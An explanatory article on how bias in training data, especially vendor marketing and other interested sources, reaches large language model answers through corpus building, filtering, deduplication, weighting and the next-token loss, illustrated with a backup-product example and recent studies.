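# How bias in training data reaches the answers of large language models and grows with wide use

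## How a language model forms an answer, and what bias means here

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, using patterns from an enormous collection of existing writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them things they once asked a search engine or a colleague. The writing in that collection was often published to sell a product or make a government look good, and such motives bias the text. Researchers have begun to measure how much of this bias reaches the answers and how much harm it does once very many people act on them.

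Suppose a buyer at a small company asks an assistant which backup product is most reliable. Backup products copy a firm's data so that the firm can restore it after a fire, a failed disk or an attack. The companies selling them wrote most of what exists on the subject: product pages, comparison guides, and whitepapers (long documents that present a vendor's view of a technical problem as general guidance). There are also a few independent tests, some of them behind paywalls. The assistant recommends one product in four fluent sentences. No vendor paid for the reply or lied to get it. Whether the reply is biased depends on where it came from and what we compare it with.

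### From text to answer

The training corpus is the text a model learns from before release. Developers assemble it from web pages, books, code and other writing, and they shape it by choosing what to keep. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software splits the text into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. This happens a vast number of times, and nobody marks which sentences are true. If most passages about reliable backup go on to name one brand, a model that also names that brand has done its pretraining task well.

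*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) puts the effect of frequency into a formula, for the case where a model has to pick between two candidates. Each candidate k starts with a weight

π(k) = c(k) / C

where c(k) is the number of times the candidate appears in the corpus and C is the total for all candidates. The framework multiplies this by a second fraction, the share of the candidate's appearances that involve the task in question. A product with 900 mentions against a rival's 100 would start at 0.9 to 0.1 on the first fraction alone, before the buyer's own requirements count for anything. Those requirements may favour the rarer product, and the commoner one can still win. The formula is an idealisation, since it uses raw counts as a stand-in for whatever the model has absorbed, but it shows why sheer volume of publishing matters.

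A pretrained model continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, have people or other models rate competing answers, and adjust it towards the answers that scored well. This can change a response from "many vendors offer backup products" to "choose this one". The model's learned memory is what it can produce after both stages without fetching documents.

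A model can also get information through retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages or documents while answering and gives their text to the model along with the question. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers. In *Invisible Source Skew*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick and the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta (2026) stress that the sources used for retrieval may be quite different from those used for training. A publisher can block the use of its content for training while allowing retrieval, or the reverse.

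Many assistants let the model decide whether to search. Kale (2025) tested this in *Look It Up*, using 783 questions about older facts and reporting results from a run in August 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, got 41.4% right with search switched off and 74.7% with search available. When it could search, it still answered 102 of the 783 questions without doing so. On another 288 questions, whose answers had changed since training, the four models tested searched between 87.5% and 93.9% of the time. Otherwise, they answered from memory that was necessarily out of date.

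Products differ even more than models do. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries, including shopping questions, to several systems. The median answer from GPT-4o with an optional search tool contained no links, while the median answer from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, contained nine. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the difference shows how the backup buyer could get a recommendation based on learned memory from one assistant and a recommendation based on nine web pages from another, with little in the wording to tell them apart.

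### Biased compared with what?

According to the review *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. This definition covers both a partial referee and a loaded die, though calling something biased is a criticism only in the referee's case. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on removing bias from language models, applies the idea to model outputs, which it considers biased when they deviate from a reference distribution in a structured way that repeats.

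Bias is systematic. It is the lean that remains after averaging the answers to a question asked many times, whereas random variation between answers is noise. Kirsten and colleagues put questions that allowed only yes, no or a mixed verdict to five AI search systems, then asked again five minutes later. Noise changed between 9% and 27% of the verdicts, even with randomness turned down wherever the system allowed it. If the backup buyer gets product A on Monday and product B on Tuesday, the assistant is unreliable but perhaps not biased.

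The definition also requires a reference point, and a surprising amount of disagreement about bias in AI comes from leaving it unstated. "A distribution is biased relative to what standard?", as *Justice After Identity* (2026) puts it. For the backup question there are at least three candidates:

- the corpus, meaning the mix of statements in the training text;
- the world, meaning how often each product really fails to restore the data;
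- a fair standard, meaning a norm for how an adviser ought to treat the parties, for example by judging every product on the same tests however much its maker publishes.

An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, give the example of a model that predicts lower educational attainment for people from developing countries. If statistics support this prediction, it is unbiased in the sense that it matches the world. Someone who thinks the model should treat all groups equally will still call it biased, because the world itself does not meet that standard.

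The choice can decide the whole result. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, measured how strongly language models associate occupations with men or women. Their score is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and zero means a perfect match. Against an even split, two Llama models from Meta scored 0.0004 and 0.0008, which is practically no bias. Against US labour statistics the same two models scored 0.123 and 0.118. Dental assistants show how this comes about. They are 92% women, so a model that associates the job equally with both sexes scores zero against equality, and against the statistics it scores

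½ × (0.08 × ln(0.08/0.5) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.5)) ≈ 0.21.

Choi and colleagues observe that most research on bias in machine learning uses equal treatment as its reference. They used countries' actual behavior instead, because countries really do behave differently. In one of their tests, a model votes as a given country on draft resolutions that failed in the UN Security Council, and the score is its distance from the vote that country actually cast. Product advice should mostly be judged against the facts too, because whether a backup restores the data is a factual question. But backup products have no equivalent of a census or voting record. Where nobody has counted the failures, the reference has to be a fair standard for weighing the available evidence.

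### Faithful to the text, wrong about the world

A corpus is a poor substitute for the world, even when its writers are honest, because they don't mention events in proportion to how often they happen. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compared US accident figures for 2006 with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. There were 101,474 motorcycle crashes that year and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged the plane. The web text mentioned motorcycle crashes 269,158 times and plane crashes 603,933 times. Motorcycle crashes were more than 1,200 times as common but got fewer than half as many mentions. The comparison is rough because the text was not confined to one country or one year, but adjusting for that could not close such a large gap.

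A model that learned those frequencies perfectly and answered accordingly would be wrong about which kind of crash happens more often, even if every news report behind the error was accurate. Gordon and Van Durme call this discrepancy between how often things are written about and how often they happen reporting bias. They trace it to ordinary norms of communication, by which people leave out what the listener already knows and pass on what the listener will find interesting. For example, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed" in the same text.

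Newer systems have inherited similar distortions. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found no systematic age difference between women and men in US workforce census data. Yet women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and nine language models trained on internet text carried the same association. ChatGPT reproduced it in 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, where the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men (Zientzia.eus, *Gender and age stereotypes are reinforced by the internet and AI*). Because the census shows no such gap, the skew is hard to explain as an accurate picture of the workforce.

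A larger corpus may not fill the gaps. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested this on models that handle images together with text. People caption a photo "at the game today!" without mentioning that 37 people are standing behind the field. In LAION, a web-scale set of captioned images, the researchers estimate that only 0.1% of captions describe where one thing is in relation to another. Models trained on such captions did badly at counting and at spatial relations, and neither more data nor larger models fixed this. Instructing annotators to write down what they would normally omit did help. The experiment concerned pictures, so it is only suggestive for product advice, but the same reasoning applies, since a thousand more brochures will leave out the same failure rates as the first thousand.

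### Interested sources

Vendors have their own reason to omit things. An interested source is one whose author gains if readers believe it, such as a vendor whitepaper or a state news agency. Such a source may be true or false. A paper on responsible AI on Dell's website advises IT departments to verify that their training data sources have backup and recovery policies. The advice is sensible, but it also creates customers for backup, and Dell sells data-protection products.

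Suppose a vendor correctly reports in a whitepaper that its product restored a ten-terabyte server in forty minutes in the vendor's own laboratory, but leaves out the slower runs on older hardware, the price of the equipment, and a rival product that needed only thirty minutes. A fact-checker who goes through the document line by line will find no errors, but a buyer who relies on it will still be misled. A reader can in principle catch an invented test result by checking that one claim, but detecting these omissions requires comparing the whitepaper with all the evidence missing from it.

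The same thing can happen one level up, in the mix of documents. Source skew is the gap between the mix of sources a model draws on and a mix that would represent the evidence fairly. It can arise without anyone intending it. Klonick and DiResta, who call it "invisible source skew", describe how routine product decisions cause it. According to the analytics firm Promptwatch, the share of ChatGPT's search citations going to the discussion site Reddit fell from 3.83% to about 0.5% in roughly a week in August 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why. For someone buying a backup product, a drop like that could mean that the recommendation draws on fewer complaints from actual customers.

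### Propagation and amplification

Suppose that products A and B restore data equally well, so an even split of recommendations would be right, but 60% of the comparisons in the corpus favour A. The corpus is then skewed towards A by 10 percentage points. If the assistant recommends A to 60% of the buyers who ask, it passes on the skew at its original size, which is called propagation. If it recommends A to 80%, the skew grows from 10 points to 30. An increase in the size of a skew between one step and the next is called amplification. If the assistant recommends A to 53%, it reduces the skew to 3 points.

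*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for software that grades students, comparing native English speakers with students still learning English. It measures how much the gap between the two groups changes from the human scores in the training data to the model's scores. A value near zero means the model has kept the gap, and a negative value means it has narrowed or reversed it. The paper also proposes that the gap can grow because training that minimises the average error gives most weight to the larger group, so the model gives too many high marks to native speakers and too many low marks to learners. A value of zero doesn't mean the scores are accurate. The assistant that recommends A to 60% of buyers has not amplified the bias in its data, but it still recommends A to too many of them.

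If models only reproduced the biases in their data, cleaner data would solve the problem. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that they do more than this. Studies typically find larger effects in the output than in the training data, and some biases appear to be new, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people. The paper's argument is about errors of human judgement, though, and commercial slant may behave differently. Commercial slant has to be measured separately and at each step, because a skew can grow at one step and shrink at another.

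For the backup question, vendors and others first publish text, and developers select some of it for the training corpus. In pretraining, the model learns what the corpus repeats, and post-training teaches it to turn what it learned into recommendations. Retrieval may add pages that a vendor published last week. The assistant then gives an answer that favours some product, and the buyer, or a purchasing program acting for the buyer, decides whether to follow it. Everyone else who asked the same assistant makes a similar decision. Some of these users publish what the assistant told them, and the next crawler collects that text too.

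## What gets into the training data, and who wrote it

Developers discard most of the web when they build a training corpus. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) started with 1.6 trillion tokens of crawled pages. Removing junk and duplicates left 200 billion, about one token in eight, and they trained each of their test models on only 29 billion of those. Every cut favors some writers over others. How much a backup vendor's whitepaper or an angry customer's complaint about the same product counts in training depends on whether a crawler can reach it, how it scores for quality, how closely it resembles other pages, and how much weight the developer gives to text of its kind.

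### Publication

Vendors give their text away because they want people to read it. An independent laboratory has to buy the equipment, run the tests and recover its costs, often by charging readers. This difference in access exists before any AI company is involved.

Companies publish a large volume of text online, even without counting product pages. *An Integrated Approach for Improving Brand Consistency of Web Content* (2020) used customer-facing text from the 2017 websites of Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States. Company histories, blogs, media releases and other non-product text came to 299,481 pages from 643 companies, or about 466 each. Governments that run free news services also have the advantage of volume, and state-coordinated text has turned up in a Chinese-language corpus.

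Companies also pay for many scientific papers. The best evidence on what this does comes from medicine, where researchers declare the funding of most trials. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the Cochrane organisation, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined studies that compared drug and device trials sponsored by manufacturers with trials funded by others. The review covered 75 studies of more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored trials had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent trials had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would.

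The written conclusions also agreed with the trial's own results less often when the manufacturer was paying, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers measured this. Standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the industry bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence an outcome without faking anything, including the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin". Companies may also fund trials they expect to win, so the 1.27 reflects how often sponsors get favorable results and doesn't measure how far they exaggerate a drug's benefit. Nineteen papers reported the size of the effect, but their data were too different to pool, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

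*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found larger effects in the independent studies. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. This difference could just about be due to chance (risk ratio 1.26, confidence interval 0.99 to 1.60). If it is real, the slant was in how the papers interpreted their results, and language models learn from that text.

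More recent figures point in the same direction. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The comparison had no group free of industry money, so it can't replace the Cochrane ratio as an estimate of the effect's size.

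Readers can correct for sponsorship only if they know about it. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, reviewed 2,046 studies on whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. Between 4% and 8% of the studies on each substance disclosed industry funding. These percentages are a minimum, because disclosure is voluntary and 52 studies had an industry-affiliated author who declared no relationship. Research on language technology has closer ties to industry. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found an industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They did not test whether the findings favored industry.

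Drug trials at least have peer review. A backup vendor timing its own product in its own laboratory has nobody looking over its shoulder.

### Crawling

Crawlers are programs that go from page to page and save the text. Website owners can ask specific crawlers to stay away by posting a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, though research suggests that the major AI crawlers mostly comply.

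Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while misinformation sites named an average of fewer than one. The share of reputable sites with such a block rose from 23% in September 2023 to close to 60% by May 2025, when the data end.

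Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites blocked CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl. This foundation's free web archive is the raw material for most open corpora, so a site that blocks CCBot affects many developers at once.

The reputable sites were also more popular, so they may block crawlers more often simply because they have more staff to manage it. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove the copies it saved earlier. And some publishers may block crawlers so that they can sell access. Klonick and DiResta report that Reddit has licensed its data to OpenAI and Google for about $60 to $70 million each. Developers with that much money can buy some of the data now missing from free crawls, but university groups can't.

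The study did not include vendors' websites, but a company that pays people to write about its product probably has little reason to hide the text from a model that recommends products. Paywalls also tilt the data toward vendors' text, because a crawler that reaches a paid test report may save only the headline and an opening paragraph. Truncated pages, including paywalled ones, make up 0.9% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus.

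### How much of the crawl is promotional

No one appears to have counted the text in any open corpus by who wrote it or paid for it. The closest substitutes sort pages by type. Wettig and colleagues had a large language model assign web pages to 24 formats, trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels, and ran the classifier over their 200 billion tokens. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all tokens. The last three columns show how two quality filters and a mix tuned to raise test scores affect each format.

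| Format | Cleaned crawl | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter | Tuned mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Organisations' news and press releases | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
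| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 16.9 |

The first four rows add up to 18.8% of the cleaned crawl, roughly twice the share of journalism. There is six times as much product-page text as user-review text. But 18.8% is a poor estimate of the share written by sources with a stake in the subject. It could be too high, because "product pages" includes university course descriptions and the organisations include charities and public agencies. It could also be too low, because a vendor's "ten best backup tools" would be counted under listicles and a sponsored trial under academic writing.

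A second study, *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025), classified the English part of HPLT, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The class described as "advertisements, commercial sites" had about 421 billion tokens, and news had about 404 billion. A page can belong to more than one class, so these counts can overlap. Both studies found at least as much openly commercial text as news.

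### Quality filters

Much of the crawl is junk, and developers now usually use a small model to choose which pages to keep. For the FineWeb-Edu filter, a large model rated a sample of pages for educational value, and a smaller one learned to reproduce the ratings with less compute. DCLM-fasttext, another widely used filter, gives high scores to text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. An older technique scores pages by how predictable they are to a model trained on Wikipedia. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) note in *propella-1* that fluent nonsense scores well under this technique.

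None of these methods accounts for who paid for a page. A vendor's article called "What is a backup, and how often do you need one?" might define its terms, go through the options in order, contain no spelling mistakes, and mention the vendor's product near the end. A customer's review might read, "lost 2 yrs of invoices, support useless, AVOID". The review is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the product restores data, but it has almost no educational value.

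The table partly supports this. Both filters remove much of the open marketing, whose share falls from 18.8% to 8.6% with FineWeb-Edu and to 5.1% with DCLM-fasttext. But FineWeb-Edu removes far more of what customers write than of what companies write about themselves. It cuts user reviews to about a tenth of their former share, while organisations' "about" pages keep roughly nine tenths of theirs. The choice of filter also determines whether reviews gain or lose ground relative to product pages. The ratio of product pages to reviews is six to one before filtering, about twenty to one with FineWeb-Edu, and a little over two to one with DCLM-fasttext.

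The formats that grow are knowledge articles, tutorials and academic writing, which skilled marketing departments imitate. In their instructions to their classifier, Wettig and colleagues caution that an organisation's description of itself can look like a knowledge article, although nobody has verified it and it may be self-promotion.

Idahl and colleagues trained a small model to label documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias on a five-level scale, and ran it over more than three billion documents. They also checked 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a large English corpus. Even the "high" tier contained documents that the model labelled as heavily commercial or pure marketing. In FineWeb-2, which puts every language through the same process, commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most across the six European languages they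 compared. The researchers checked the model's labels against another model's labels rather than human judgement, so errors that both models made would not have shown up.

Filtering for quality does not reliably reduce other biases either. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpora on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes. Keeping only the top tenth of documents raised the stereotype score by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. The drop may be noise, because changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in a smaller model's scores.

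### Copies and paraphrases

Developers also delete duplicates, often before they score text for quality. Vendors' text is copied more than anyone else's, so this reduces its share of the training data, but by less than one might expect.

Suppose the vendor's whitepaper, with its accurate but selective test result, contains the sentence "The product restored a ten-terabyte server in forty minutes." The vendor quotes it in a press release, which forty resellers paste into their own websites. Twelve partner firms, which earn their living by installing the product, write blog posts in their own words. One writes, "Recovering a ten-terabyte server took only forty minutes." Counting the whitepaper and the press release, 54 pages now report the result of a single test.

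A common way to find near-copies is to list every run of, say, three consecutive words in each text and calculate

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of runs that the two texts share, divided by the number of different runs in both together. The vendor's sentence has seven runs and the partner's has six. The only one they share is "a ten-terabyte server", so the score is 1/12, or about 0.08, while a word-for-word copy scores 1. Real systems compare whole pages. MinHash, the method behind the version of HPLT that Myntti and colleagues used, estimates the score from short fingerprints, because comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long.

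Removing duplicates reduces the original press release and its forty pasted copies to one page. The whitepaper stays, because one shared sentence is a tiny part of a long document, and so do the twelve blog posts. This cuts the vendor's pages by about three quarters but still leaves fourteen for one test by an interested party, compared with perhaps one page from an independent laboratory, or none if its report is behind a paywall. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because at 0.08 the software would also delete legitimate articles that happen to be about ten-terabyte servers.

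### Weighting

Finally, developers decide how much of each kind of text the model will see. Some add extra material from sites such as Wikipedia, and some add machine-written paraphrases of documents they like. To find the best mix, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different random mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the highest predicted performance. They aimed for high scores on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the sensible ending to a passage.

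The last column of the table shows the tuned mix. Tutorials rise from 3.6% to 20.3% and academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9%. News articles fall by about two thirds, and user reviews almost disappear. A larger model trained on this mix of formats averaged 53.4% on nine tests, compared with 51.6% for one trained on the original mix.

Myntti and colleagues reached a compatible result by training a separate model on each type of text. The model trained on advertising and commercial sites was among the worst, which gives developers a self-interested reason to remove such text. News also did surprisingly badly, while opinionated writing such as reviews and blogs did well. The tests used to compare the models mostly measure school knowledge and common sense. Tuning the training mix on them favors people who write explanations, including vendors who write good ones. It doesn't show whether the model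 will give fair advice on backup products, and it may lead developers to discard much of the journalism and customer experience that such advice would need.

### Closed corpora and the Spirit Airlines sale

All these measurements come from open corpora. The leading developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't tell what share of the text behind Claude, GPT or Gemini came from vendors, which filters it went through, or how much weight it got. There is little public evidence. Wettig and colleagues note that Meta's paper on Llama 3 briefly mentions reducing "over-represented" data, and they cite work that inferred the make-up of a private corpus from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens. Neither would reveal who paid for a page. Klonick and DiResta complain that there is "no ingredient label" for a model's picture of the world.

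Developers can also buy text that was never on the web. Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, shut down in May 2026, and in August Google won the bankruptcy auction for its internal data with a $10 million bid. According to Klonick and DiResta, the lot included roughly 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, 7.2 billion records of competitors' fares and 30 million lines of code. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds but withdrew its objection in November after Google accepted new terms. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Google must leave out employees' medical, drug-testing, safety and disciplinary records, let an independent assessor review the anonymised data, and not try to identify anyone.

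Most of the people who wrote the staff emails weren't trying to persuade the public, so in that respect the emails may be more candid than anything on a company's website. But a healthy firm won't hand over 100 million internal emails, so Klonick and DiResta expect that models may learn how businesses work disproportionately from businesses that failed. The privacy terms could also skew the data slightly, since safety and disciplinary files are where a company records some of its mistakes. The size of the effect will depend on how much weight the emails get in training. Google has said that it intends to use the data to train AI models, but outsiders can't check how much weight any one dataset gets.

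## How repetition in the data becomes a belief, and how the source gets lost

In pretraining, a model learns to assign probabilities to the next token in a mix of text chosen by its developers. Training aims only to reduce the model's average prediction error, which doesn't measure whether the text is true or who wrote it. If vendors repeat a claim often enough, the model can come to believe it, in the limited sense that it answers as if the claim were true. It usually doesn't attribute the claim to the vendors.

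### The next-token loss

The number is called the next-token loss. For a corpus of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where the sum runs over every token, θ stands for the model's internal numbers (its parameters), and p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, based on the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum. One at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. Training changes θ step by step to bring the average down.

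Suppose the words "the most reliable backup product is" occur many times in the corpus, followed by A in a share q of cases and by B in the rest. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss at these places is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest at p = q. With q = 0.7, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. Sitting on the fence at 0.5 raises it to 0.69. Overconfidence is worse still: at 0.9 the loss is 0.76, because the three cases in ten where B follows become so expensive.

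The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data, and any skew in them keeps its original size. Real models only approximate this, because few contexts repeat word for word and a model has to generalise from similar passages. An assistant also has to turn its probabilities into one answer, and that step can enlarge the skew.

### Consistent errors

Language models might favor true statements over equally common false ones, perhaps because true statements fit together. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied frequencies would split the probability equally between the two solutions.

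When the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, the correct ones scored 59.0% with a model of 86 million parameters. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the correct ones scored 48.8%, which was below half mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to three billion parameters also showed no preference for truth over a consistent false rule. Which answer the model preferred then depended on how often the false rule appeared. With the rule in 60% of the solutions, the model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs, and with the rule in 80%, it did so in 90%. These percentages count which answer ranked higher, however narrowly, so they don't show that the model enlarged the skew in the data.

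Marketing resembles the consistent kind of error. Customers who misremember a product will make different mistakes, while a vendor's whitepaper, press release and partner blogs all contain the same claim. Mathematics is a strange stand-in for product advice, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, but a version with Wikipedia paragraphs gave similar results. Half of the text had its names swapped according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models then preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The pattern had one exception, for which Krestnikov has no explanation. When a false rule corrupted only the first step of a calculation, the models preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs.

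### A question worded like marketing copy

The loss makes a model match the frequencies that follow a given context, and the user's question is part of the context. Suppose that 90% of marketing passages comparing backup products say that A is the most reliable, while only 20% of independent passages say so. An ideal predictor would then combine them as

P(claim | question) = P(marketing | question) × 0.9 + P(independent | question) × 0.2

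where P(marketing | question) is the probability that text worded like the question comes from marketing. If the corpus contains equal amounts of both and the question is neutral, the claim gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Now suppose the buyer asks about the same products in marketing language, such as which "enterprise-grade solution delivers seamless recovery". If marketing uses such phrases four times as often as independent writing does, text with this wording is 80% likely to be marketing. The claim's probability rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the buyer instead asks like a disappointed customer, in words four times as common in independent writing, the probability is 0.34.

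The developers' choice of filter can also change how likely a model is to repeat the claim. Suppose product pages stand for marketing and user reviews for independent writing. The DCLM-fasttext filter leaves a little over two parts product pages to one part user reviews, which would give the claim a probability of about 69% on a neutral question. FineWeb-Edu leaves a ratio of about twenty to one, which would give it 87%. Real corpora contain many other kinds of text, so these figures only illustrate how much the answer could depend on a filter that developers choose for other reasons.

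The equation describes what a good predictor would do, however it works internally. Nobody has found a value such as "80% marketing" stored inside a language model. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of the same form to explain why models sometimes give a wrong answer when they could have produced the right one. In this equation, associations from pretraining compete to supply the answer, in place of types of source. In the paper's example, the question describes a musician who was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars, and the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The model picks Clapton, but only Stewart fits, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training text connected Clapton more strongly with the record label, and that this association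 outweighed the clue about the All-Stars.

They also tested the effect of repetition directly by inventing 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth, and training the last few layers of three existing models on text about them. They then varied how often one of the shared facts appeared with one person rather than the other. The fact was equally true of both people, yet the models increasingly associated it with whichever person it appeared with more often. On the researchers' scale of preference, the effect rose from 0.013 at the lowest setting to 0.564 at the highest in Ministral-3, from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, and from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

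This is similar to comparing two equally good backup products, one of them from a vendor with a larger marketing department. The effect went in the same direction in all three models, but it was almost nine times as large in one as in another. So how often a vendor repeats a claim isn't enough to predict how much the claim will influence a particular model.

### Where the source goes

When the question sounds like marketing, the claim gets 76%, of which 72 points come from marketing passages and 4 from independent ones. A reader who knew this would treat the answer as vendors' opinion, but the assistant writes only "A is the most reliable", which doesn't show where the 76% came from.

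Some information about sources is lost before training. A web page usually shows who published it, if only in its address, but developers commonly reduce pages to plain text. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models trained on news together with details of its origin, notes that this removes the outlet's identity. Keeping those details gave a modest but consistent benefit at the model sizes tested. The study was about geography, with the aim of giving answers that suit the reader's country, and did not test whether a model would rely less on some outlets than on others.

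Repetition removes more of the information about the source. A vendor may explain in its whitepaper that its own engineers timed a restore at forty minutes, while a partner repeats only the figure in a blog post. Each time the claim appears in the training data without its source, the model becomes more likely to produce it without one. A buyer who asks about restore times usually doesn't mention a source either, so the probability the model gives an answer combines the text of everyone who wrote on the subject.

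### Word associations in real corpora

Invented people and made-up percentages can show a mechanism, but they don't show how closely it describes a model trained on real text. One way to check is to count which words occur together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words, u and v, appear near each other with how often they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

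If a brand occurs in one passage in 1,000 and the word "reliable" in one in 100, they would occur together by chance in one passage in 100,000. If they occur together in eight in 100,000, the PMI is log₂ 8 = 3. A PMI of zero means no association. PMI depends only on how often the words appear, separately and together, so "A is not reliable" counts as much as "A is reliable".

Yahia and colleagues used PMI to study social stereotypes in over 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Their tests pair a stereotyped sentence with a contrasting one, such as a sentence calling the people of Italy "lazy" and another calling them "diligent", and record which one the model assigns a higher probability. A model that favors the stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs has no overall lean. For each pair, they also calculated how much more strongly "Italy" is associated with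 "lazy" than with "diligent" in the corpus, counting words that appear up to 40 words apart.

OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, showed stereotypes early in pretraining. Its score on the CrowS-Pairs stereotype test rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of the total. In a separate run with the same starting point, the score rose from 46% before training to 55% after 6,000 steps and 58% after 20,000, then changed little. General language ability improved over the same period, which is consistent with the model learning stereotypes along with other patterns in which words go together.

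The model tended to lean most towards the stereotype on the sentence pairs with the strongest stereotyped associations in the corpus. This correlation was absent before training. From step 2,000 onwards, it was consistently significant on both tests and in both models that Yahia and colleagues checked, even after they adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. A correlation can't establish that the word counts caused the lean, but Tong and colleagues deliberately changed the frequencies in an experiment and got the expected result.

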